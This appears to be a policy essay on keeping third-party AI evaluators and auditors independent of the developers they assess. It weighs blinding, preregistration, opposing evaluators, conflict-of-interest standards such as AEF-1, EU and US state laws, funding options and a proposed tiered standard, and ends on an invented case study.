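Blinding means keeping scorers from knowing which system produced an answer. It can stop them from favouring a company they hope to work for, and it costs little. It also works with confidential material, because it doesn't require anyone to publish anything. But it can't prevent someone from choosing easy questions or publishing only the good results.

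The main difficulty is that models have recognisable styles. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier that could tell with very high accuracy which model had written a text, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found the task fairly straightforward. People are probably worse at it than a classifier, but a rater who has spent months on one developer's projects may know the style of its models well. Another model could rewrite all the answers in the same style, though this might remove some of the qualities the scorers are supposed to judge. The content of an answer can also reveal which model wrote it, even after rewording.

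Evaluators can check whether blinding worked by asking scorers to guess which model wrote each answer. With two models, blinding has failed if the scorers are right far more than half the time. Partial blinding still helps. If half of the biased raters in the earlier example could no longer recognise the house model, its undeserved lead would drop from 63 Elo points to about 31.

Robertson (2011) also recommends blinding for experts who advise laypeople. Even if an expert recognises the AI model she is evaluating, an intermediary could hide whether the developer, an insurer or a regulator is paying for her opinion. The forensic psychologists in Murrie and colleagues' experiment favoured the side they thought had hired them, so hiding the client should remove much of that bias. It wouldn't work for an evaluator embedded at OpenAI.

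### Fixing the test plan in advance

A fixed plan makes it harder to choose the most convenient result afterwards. If an evaluator makes ten independent comparisons where there is no real difference, they have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. If they had to choose beforehand which comparison would count, the chance would be 5 per cent.

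Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones (8 per cent). Researchers had publicly registered a main outcome in advance for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they had been free to choose.

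Registration may not fully explain the change. Ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, so a new treatment had less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their small sample can't show that registration caused the change. The study is also weak evidence about commercial bias in particular, since drug companies had contributed money or medicine to 23 of the 25 later trials and nearly all of those still found no benefit.

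*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) provides stronger evidence, using results from 4,810 drug trials. In trials registered late, suspiciously many main results fell just within the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Trials registered before they began showed no such excess, and the difference remained after accounting for differences between sponsors. Oostrom also found less sponsorship bias in registered trials. However, Decker and Ottaviani cite a study of economics experiments in which registration alone made no difference but a complete analysis plan did. An AI evaluator should therefore not only name the test but also commit to the prompts, the number of attempts and the threshold for concern.

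AI researchers have started to do this, although *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that research venues in the field don't require it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, prompts and pass marks in a file and recorded the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further by fixing its plan in March 2026 and applying it to six models released afterwards, so the researchers couldn't have tried the tests on those models first.

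Confidentiality is not much of an obstacle, because an evaluator can publish the plan's fingerprint now and the plan itself later, or never. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, accepts a plan lodged with a credible third party. It also asks evaluators to state what results would have changed their conclusion. A recognisable model is not an obstacle either.

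Fixing an evaluation plan in advance makes projects longer and more stressful for researchers, and the plan can miss a danger that nobody expected. Evaluators should therefore be free to add tests as long as they label them as additions. A developer could still propose a weak plan or withhold the report, but if a third party registered every evaluation at the start, readers would at least know how many there had been.

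### Evaluators with opposite interests

Two evaluators with opposite biases can sometimes be better than one. In Moore and colleagues' negotiation experiment, sellers' agents valued the company too highly and buyers' agents too low, but their average was $13.7 million, close to the professors' figure of $14 million. Showing readers unbiased advice alongside biased advice may also help. Cain and colleagues found in their 2011 paper that this was one way to get people to discount biased advice enough.

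An opposing team can expose an easy set of tests or a half-hearted search for dangerous abilities, which blinding can't. It has every reason to ask, for example, why the first team stopped after five attempts. This works even if everyone recognises the model, because both sides already know whose it is.

But averaging works only if the biases are about equal, and a decision on whether to release a model has no midpoint. Opponents can also exaggerate to move the compromise. Cain describes a mock trial in which the median award was $15 million when lawyers asked for $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when they asked for $50 million to $150 million, even though the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations weren't evidence. Robertson found that having an unbiased adviser was the strongest influence on how well laypeople decided, so one neutral evaluator, if available,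 is probably better than two partisans.

A second evaluator roughly doubles the bill. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, two of the lightest audits would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because the most motivated opponent is a competitor, and no developer will show a competitor how it trains its models. A bounty hunter with no ties to another developer could take the competitor's place if she signs a confidentiality agreement and a neutral grader decides what counts as a fault.

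### Publishing the data

If an evaluator publishes every attempt and its score, anyone can check for grading mistakes, a conveniently chosen threshold or a summary more favourable than the results. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, public data raised trust in a study by 4 per cent, while proprietary data lowered it by 20 per cent. Publication can't reveal tests that nobody ran, though a record of all the attempts would show how hard the testers tried.

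Re-analysis can overturn a published conclusion, but it may come late. GlaxoSmithKline's trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers was published in 2001 as evidence that the drug worked. Independent researchers re-analyzed the raw data and reported in 2015 that the drug had done no better than a placebo on any outcome chosen in advance, and that the original report had played down serious harms. A new AI model may be obsolete within months, so outsiders would need its evaluation data before or soon after its release.

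Open data has a drawback in AI that it doesn't have in medicine, because later models can learn from published questions and answers. Some records could also reveal trade secrets or help people build weapons. An evaluator could instead publish a random sample, chosen by someone independent of both the evaluator and the developer, or give the full records to a second team bound by confidentiality. The sample can be small. If testers had wrongly graded 5 per cent of 1,000 attempts, a random sample of 100 would include at least one mistake more than 99 per cent of the time. Someone would still have to notice the mistake, which is harder when the grading was a matter of opinion.

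## What independence do current AI laws and standards require?

Few laws specify how independent an AI evaluator must be, so most evaluators follow voluntary standards. These standards mostly require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but the experiments on disclosure suggest that this is weak protection. Some governments have started to go further. The European Commission can now appoint its own experts to examine a model, Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, and California has passed a law barring auditors from negotiating for jobs with companies they are auditing.

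### AEF-1 and its checklist

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators largely wrote this standard for themselves. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it.

Section 2.2 has the firmest rule on conflicts, requiring that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 covers publishing a conflict-of-interest policy, and section 2.4 requires evaluators to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest". A checklist turns the provisions into questions, such as whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator with a serious conflict can still meet these provisions, as long as the developer doesn't control the evaluator and the evaluator discloses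 the conflict.

Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist misses many conflicts, and illustrates this with an invented case. A man helps found an AI company with his father's money, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group, which his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these ties or the job offer.

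The most obvious gap is that the employment question covers only current employment, while the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to a researcher who consulted for OpenAI, contributed to the safety document for its GPT-4o model and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist omits his recent job.

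Neither case shows that anyone was biased, and a former employee may know better than anyone where to look for problems. Section 2.4 is broader than the checklist, since a job offer is surely a potential conflict of interest. METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, despite the "No" on its checklist. But the checklist alone would mislead a reader, and a less candid evaluator could use the narrow question as an excuse to say nothing. The Forum could fix this by adding a question about the past few years and another about current job talks.

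Section 2.2 also covers only the developer under evaluation. OpenAI could control an evaluator that was assessing Anthropic, and the evaluator would only have to disclose OpenAI's shareholding. Likewise, if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire would only have to disclose that stake for its work at OpenAI. Two American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. They treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

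AEF-1 covers shares held directly by an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependant, but not those held by a sibling or close friend. The Forum had to set some limit, because few people know what shares their siblings own. But evaluators usually know if a sibling runs the company they are evaluating, so a question about relatives in senior jobs would be easy to answer.

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Adding a question to the checklist could fix the disclosure problem. Only a change in who controls access would remove the developer's leverage, so that problem isn't really a fault in the checklist.

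A broader complaint is that AEF-1 ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work. Bak-Coleman contrasts its 19 pages with the one-page policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. A shorter policy isn't necessarily better, because an open question relies on people to recognise their own conflicts, which they are bad at. But medical journals have already had to deal with most of these problems, and the Forum could have borrowed their solutions.

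People involved in the project contacted Bak-Coleman after an earlier post and pointed to AEF-1 as their answer. There is no sign yet of a public reply to the objections to AEF-1 itself, which were published only on 3 December.

### What evaluators and OpenAI want from embedding

The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 sets stricter conditions for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people had signed it when it was published, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. Under its terms, evaluation groups "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies" and should have no "other significant commercial business with them". The ownership condition covers all frontier companies, so it would stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator of Anthropic. It probably wouldn't affect Goodfire, since a minority investor doesn't own or govern a company. The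 condition on other business would seem to exclude Accenture because of its partnership with Anthropic.

The letter is also the only one of these voluntary documents that directly addresses retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and "funding mechanisms that give them confidence" that an unflattering report won't cost them their income. Such funding would help an evaluator that loses a contract, but it can't replace access to the developer's next model. A developer can nearly always give a reason other than the report for not inviting an evaluator back.

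The letter's publication terms would give developers only a limited time to remove material, and only to protect things like security, privacy and critical intellectual property. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce falls well short of this, because Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce announced the pilot. Transluce may reasonably have decided that limited access was better than none, but the pilot shows how little power evaluators have to insist on their own minimum conditions.

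OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors four days after the letter. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants them to check its "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Each safety case has to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. These specific claims are easier to test than a general assurance. OpenAI also wants assessors to ask whether its staff followed the conditions in a safety case, and whether its training methods reward deception.

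The arrangement still gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI expects to divide the work among several assessors according to their expertise, and it would choose who gets which part. Each assessor could do an honest job on one part without anyone judging the whole. The industry's general position is even looser. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as something developers use "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when that is.

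### Experts whom the European Commission appoints

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest independence rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric ones, before they go on sale. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and bars them from consulting work that conflicts with their independence. The developer still chooses the notified body and pays its fees, much as companies do with their financial auditors. These rules don't apply to people who evaluate general-purpose models such as GPT-6 or Claude.

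Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of those models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). It can also choose independent experts to run the evaluations. Detailed rules for this, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

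The Commission can demand as much access as the developer gives its own employees, including to the model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the experts were testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. The experts therefore don't need the developer's goodwill to do their work, which removes the stake that AEF-1 can't address. They may want the Commission to appoint them again, but the Commission has much less to gain than the developer from a flattering result.

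The Commission must "take into account" any shared ownership, management, staff or resources when it judges an expert's independence. It must also consider contracts with any AI provider, not just the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. It must consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before, but the regulation doesn't specify whether this should count for or against them. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

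The Commission weighs these factors, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. In principle, it could appoint someone who left Anthropic a month earlier, although this would be hard to defend because the AI Act requires experts to be independent of any provider. Developers can object to an expert, but an objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This high bar is a sensible safeguard, and much better than OpenAI's right to approve each member of Transluce's team.

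The advocacy group Future of Life Institute criticised the draft in April. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) compared it with the rules for experts who assess medicines and food. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for drug companies in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish the declarations. The AI draft didn't require experts to declare their interests, but the Commission added this requirement in the final version.

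Uuk also wanted a 12-month ban on joining a developer after an evaluation, but the final regulation doesn't include one. It does require the outside lawyers and technical experts who see the Commission's files on a developer's behalf to tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. This rule is meant to protect trade secrets, but it shows that tracking people's later jobs is practical.

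Until August 2028, Uuk would let people evaluate models straight after leaving a developer, provided they had cut their current ties. After that, a conflict with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude them, and older ties to the developer under evaluation, going back three years, would count as a factor. Uuk's reason was that too few qualified evaluators work outside the industry. The shortage is real, but a complete exemption for past jobs seems too generous when the Commission could assign a former OpenAI employee to a different company's model.

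### Evaluators whom developers hire under the EU's code

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for the riskiest ones, with exceptions, such as when they can't find anyone qualified. The developer hires these evaluators itself. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) distinguishes them from the experts the Commission appoints.

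The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says that evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, is designing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July.

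Taken literally, that would exclude anyone the developer pays. A score can reflect degrees of independence, so an evaluator that gets 5 per cent of its income from a developer scores higher than one that gets 60 per cent. But if the AI Office simply adds the scores together, an evaluator with excellent staff could make up for a serious conflict of interest. A minimum score for independence would prevent this. The AI Office chose participants mainly for their experience in evaluating models or their work on AI governance, so some of those advising it on the scores will presumably be scored themselves. The AI Office says its views may change.

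Developers would still have some influence even if independence scores were perfect. Martino Lena points out that developers make many debatable choices, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose them as choices. She proposes requiring developers to fill in a public list of these decisions. Hungary has proposed a more direct approach, putting EU safety teams inside the developers. The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluation and has asked experts for advice in another *Call for participants*.

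### American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. A developer could apparently comply by saying it didn't use any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and doesn't require an outside audit either.

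Illinois has a stricter law. SB 315, passed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies but doesn't name a body to approve them.

Much will depend on what "financially independent" means. Suppose an auditor charges each of four developers $500,000 a year and earns another $500,000 elsewhere. Each developer provides 20 per cent of the auditor's income, which is above the usual warning level in financial auditing. If the auditor increased its other income to about $1.3 million, each developer's share would fall to 15 per cent, but the four together would still provide 60 per cent. The auditor would then be fairly independent of any one developer but still very dependent on the industry.

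Other states have chosen voluntary schemes that rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for approving them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO can accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO must have "no operational or management dependence" on that company, and must report changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency will consult working groups that must include both safety experts and engineers from AI companies, so the companies will have some say in the standards their assessors must meet.

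No developer has to hire an IVO, but a favourable audit could be valuable. Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm its AI caused, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million claim, and an audit reduces its chance of losing from 50 to 40 per cent. The audit is then worth $10 million, many times its likely price. This gives developers a good reason to get an audit, but also to look for a lenient IVO. Connecticut's pilot scheme creates a similar incentive, since companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. The state can approve up to five IVOs, which gives companies some choice.

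A companion California law, AB 1405, has the clearest rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. According to the bill summary published by CalMatters, registered auditors can't be "seeking, soliciting, negotiating for, or accepting employment with an auditee" while they take part in its audit. They also can't audit a company if they have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. AEF-1, by contrast, would accept the same conflict if the evaluator disclosed it.

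AB 1405 probably wouldn't have applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks systems a company needs in order to comply with state law, but METR was estimating how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it won't cover much of the most important work by outside evaluators. An auditor could also wait until the day after the audit to start talking about a job. The registry doesn't have to be running until 2029.

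### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals would go further than most states have. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was still a discussion draft in June, also provides for assessments twice a year. It would override some state AI laws and give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

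The immunity would protect a small evaluator from a developer that threatened to sue over a critical report, which is one of the protections the Forum requested in its letter. But it would also protect an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model or sincerely underestimated a client's risks, since neither is wilful misconduct. Financial auditors have at least some reason to fear lawsuits from their clients' investors. It would be better to limit the immunity to lawsuits brought by the developer.

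Kalkar and colleagues argue that politicians have embraced IVOs before anyone has worked out how to keep these organizations independent. They propose that an IVO record in advance what evidence it needs, and that an arbitrator settle the dispute if a developer refuses to provide it. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. They also worry that most of the laws focus on catastrophes and ignore the everyday harms of AI products. They may be right, but two of them work for Humane Intelligence, which could gain a lot of business if IVOs covered ordinary companies too.

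The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. Neither federal bill is law. Among existing rules, only the Commission's appointment of experts takes both the choice of evaluator and the payment away from the developer.

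People in Washington worry about evaluators' ideological ties as well as their financial ones. Curi reports attacks on some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has put a lot of money into reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to be neutral in both finances and ideology. Evaluators could still hold opinions, but they couldn't decide the result beforehand. This is reasonable, but a regulator can check an evaluator's finances much more easily than its open-mindedness, and a government that disliked an evaluator's findings could use a test of ideology to get rid of it.

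### The main rules compared

| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What it bans | What it only discloses or weighs | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Usually the developer, by granting access | Developer or donors | Control by the developer | Competitors' shareholdings, close family's shares, current jobs | Nobody |
| Forum's letter (voluntary) | Developer | Not fixed | Ownership or control by frontier companies, other significant business with them, contingent fees | Other conflicts | Nobody |
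| EU notified bodies | Developer | Developer | Ties to the developer or its competitors, conflicting consultancy | Little | National authorities |
| EU-appointed experts | Commission | Commission | Loss of independence during the appointment | Shared ownership or staff, contracts in at least the past 12 months | Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Usually the developer | The developer's financial, managerial or operational influence | Degrees of independence, under the planned scores | AI Office |
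| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company under audit | Usually that company | Contingent fees, job talks during an audit, interests that impair independence | Changes in an IVO's funding | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Financial dependence on frontier companies | Unclear | No body named to approve auditors |

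## What independence standard would suit AI oversight?

Most current rules let AI developers choose their evaluators, and often pay them too. Auditors in Gujarat became far more honest when factories could no longer choose or pay them, so a better standard for AI should start with who chooses and pays the evaluators.

### Who could pay?

A developer that pays its own evaluators can get a lot of testing done quickly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. The size of the investment arguably makes Accenture's conflict of interest worse, because a consultancy that has invested $1 billion in evaluating AI needs developers to keep buying evaluations. Stanciuc reports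 that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

Developers could instead pay into a shared fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie proposed one, the AI Assessment Fund, in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million when the largest companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems. The fund would set entry requirements for evaluators, such as a record of red-teaming and good security, and rotate them between companies after a set period. It would also give evaluators a protected channel for reporting interference.

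The fund would probably have enough money. Suppose ten developers each need two evaluations a year at $600,000 each, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for their lightest audit. The total is $12 million, which a single developer could cover with 0.05 per cent of $24 billion. Deeper audits would cost more, but money doesn't look like the main obstacle.

A bigger weakness is that joining would be voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues describe two similar arrangements that depend on goodwill. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord jointly fund factory safety programmes, but no brand has to sign. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. Capital spending is also a poor basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computers may have little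 capital spending while the cloud company that owns them has a great deal. Basing the charge on computing power, whether owned or rented, would be fairer.

A compulsory levy would cover companies that prefer to stay out. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes developers pay in advance into a fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them as they complete agreed stages of work. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use. One precedent is the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their trials. But passing such a law may take years, and politicians could later cut the budget, as they have cut that of the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors.

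Brundage and colleagues see promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares only about the losses it has to cover. Under a policy that pays at most $500 million, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that AI's risks may be global and systemic, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They add that strong liability laws would be necessary.

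Large customers such as banks and hospitals want accurate information about a model before they buy it. But each would rather another customer paid for that information, and a customer that has already built its products on a model may not welcome bad news about it. Customers also have little reason to fund tests of models that a developer uses only internally.

Philanthropic funding needs no new law and has paid for most of METR's work. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the field as it grows. Donors also have interests of their own. An earlier fundraising post by elizabethbarnes said that METR was open to donations from AI company employees if they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers, but METR now refuses all donations from frontier company employees.

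Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these alternatives, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026, and the European Commission's power to appoint its own experts is the clearest step so far. A compulsory levy seems best for evaluations that inform release decisions, because the developer can neither choose the evaluator nor withhold the funding. Philanthropists can still fund evaluations of questions that officials overlook, and developers can reasonably pay for tests that only their own engineers will use.

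### Stricter rules for more important findings

A test used to persuade a regulator to allow a release needs stricter safeguards than one used to help an engineer fix a fault. The standard proposed below therefore has stricter rules when more depends on a finding. It is new, and nobody has adopted it. Most of its percentages and time limits are judgement calls, since nobody has tested which values work.

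| | Internal research | Public claim | Release or legal decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in any frontier developer | Disclosure | None for anyone who scores tests or draws conclusions | None for anyone except advisers with no say in the result |
| Other business with developers | Disclosure | None with the developer under evaluation | None with any frontier developer |
| Job talks with a frontier developer | Disclosure | Immediate recusal and a review of past work | Immediate recusal and a review of past work |
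| Income from any one frontier developer and its staff | No limit | At most 25% | At most 10% |
| Funders' shares in developers | Disclosure | Publication; large holders count towards the income cap | Publication; large holders count towards the income cap |
| Past work for the developer | Disclosure | 12-month gap | 24-month gap |
| Later job with the developer | No limit | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
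| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer, from an accredited pool | Random draw from an accredited pool |
| Who pays | Anyone | Developer (fixed fee) or donors | Compulsory levy (fixed fee) |
| Back-checks | None | 1 in 10 evaluations | 1 in 5 evaluations |
| Access | By agreement | Under a published contract | Guaranteed by law |
| Publication | Developer decides | Evaluator decides, but leaves out genuine secrets | Same, and the regulator gets the full report |

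Contingent fees are banned at every level. "Shares" includes unvested shares and options but not diversified funds. Before they start testing, evaluators must also register any evaluation meant for public or official use.

A developer can't use a finding for a more important purpose unless an evaluator who meets the stricter rules for that purpose repeats the work. Otherwise, the developer could run twenty loosely supervised tests as internal research and put the best result in its launch announcement.

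### The evidence for each rule

No good study has measured how owning shares affects AI evaluators. The case for banning them from owning shares relies on experiments in which people unknowingly favoured the side they worked for, and in which disclosure made some advisers more biased. The ban covers competitors' shares because a tester who owns part of OpenAI might profit from a harsh report on Anthropic. Kalkar and colleagues would also recuse anyone whose immediate family has shares in the company under evaluation, which seems sensible. They would bar evaluators from selling advice on fixing the problems they find, as American law bars auditors from selling many other services. The evidence that such services corrupted financial audits is mixed, but an evaluator can give them up fairly easily.

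The income caps start from the 10 to 15 per cent that financial auditors treat as a warning sign. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator that works only for four of them gets an average of 25 per cent of its income from each, so a lower cap on evaluations for public claims could exclude most specialist firms. The 10 per cent cap is practical only with a levy, which doesn't count towards the cap because no single developer can withhold the money. METR's old limit of 50 per cent on donations from AI company employees was much too high, since few organisations could lose half their income without dismissing staff.

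Donations from a developer's current employees count towards the cap. So do donations from former employees who still have shares, because otherwise a rich donor could avoid the cap by resigning. A foundation's grants count as a developer's money if more than a tenth of the foundation's assets are shares in that developer. An evaluator that gets 20 per cent of its budget from such a foundation has used most of its 25 per cent allowance. This rule addresses Bak-Coleman's doubt that putting a charity between an investor and an evaluator removes the investor's influence. Few funders publish their holdings, so evaluators would have to ask about them and refuse large gifts from funders who won't answer.

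Less evidence supports the waiting periods between jobs. Forensic experts favoured the side they thought had hired them, but nobody knows how quickly such loyalty fades after someone leaves an employer. The waiting period after an evaluation is mainly meant to stop a tester from postponing job talks until the day after she finishes. It applies only to the developer she judged, so she could still work elsewhere in the industry. California, where most leading American developers are based, generally voids contracts that stop people from changing jobs, so this rule would probably need a law.

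The best-supported rule is that someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator. The Gujarat experiment supports it, as do studies of vehicle testing in Chile and New York, which found that inspectors became more lenient when customers could go elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee choose among evaluators' bids, using rotation or a competition when several qualify. A random draw among the qualified bidders is simpler and gives a committee less chance to favour one of them. The developer could object to a documented conflict or a lack of expertise, but couldn't choose the replacement. Each appointment could last three years, so that an evaluator doesn't leave just as it starts to understand the developer's systems.

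The fee has to cover thorough work, which many of Gujarat's old audit fees didn't. A second team would then back-check one evaluation in five, the same share of readings that the researchers re-measured in Gujarat. If a back-check costs half as much as the original evaluation, this adds 10 per cent to the total bill. The second team should run some new tests as well as repeat old ones, in case the first team stopped too early. Nobody should learn in advance which evaluations will be checked, because evaluators could misuse that information, as KPMG did with stolen inspection lists. Kalkar and colleagues would make evaluators correct minor problems and pay for any reanalysis themselves. Evaluators with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments.

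METR's report on four companies' internal models provides unusually direct evidence for guaranteeing evaluators access. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and some of its judgement calls, such as setting a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. An evaluator with a legal right to return could argue more without risking its access. Voluntary pledges don't provide that security. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's first embedded assessments still fell short of its chief executive's promise.

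Guaranteed access has to include computing power. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, in which teams that designed the tests but didn't control the resources to run them were at most partly independent. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) observes that the debate over access to models has neglected how much data and computing power auditors need. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should hold it against a developer if it withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

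The right to publish matters because selective publication explains much of the bias in sponsored drug trials. A developer would have 30 days to request the removal of secrets, and an arbitrator would settle any dispute. The evaluator would state in the report what was missing and how this affected the conclusions. If several evaluators worked on a model, they could also publish their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum wants.

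### Raters and red-teamers

Few raters own shares in a developer, and most never write a conclusion about a model. They mainly need protection from whoever checks their work. A client that rejects a rater's work should have to explain why, and the rater should be able to appeal to someone outside the team that built the model. Developers shouldn't tell raters whose model they are judging. Outside experts should set the answers to golden questions, the pre-answered items used to check raters, so that raters don't earn bonuses for agreeing with the developer's reward model.

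Stricter rules make sense when a company advertises that people prefer its model. A separate organisation should recruit and pay the raters, and exclude anyone who has worked on the company's projects in the past six months, because they may recognise and favour its style. Six months is a guess, but the organisation could test whether it is long enough by asking raters to identify the models. A supplier that sells training data to a developer shouldn't publish rankings that include that developer's models.

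Red-teamers should get a flat fee plus a bounty for faults they find. The red-teamer in the earlier example needed a 20 per cent chance of winning a $10,000 bounty to make it worth giving up $2,000 of ordinary work. If she also gets $1,500 for the week, a 5 per cent chance is enough, so she would keep looking for faults after the model had become much harder to break.

Kalkar and colleagues oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures. They are right about evaluators who decide whether a model is safe, but a red-teamer who only looks for faults needs a reason to keep looking. The same person therefore shouldn't do both jobs on one project. A neutral grader on a fixed fee should decide how serious each fault is, using a scale published before the search begins. The developer should also report how many people tried to break the model and for how long.

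### A worked case

Fernhill is an invented nonprofit with an income of $10 million a year. Employees of a developer called Orrin donate 40 per cent of this, and foundations with no large stake in AI provide the rest. One Fernhill tester used to work at Orrin and has $500,000 of its shares, which she can't sell. Another is in talks about a job at Orrin. Orrin wants Fernhill to test whether Orrin's new model can break into computer networks.

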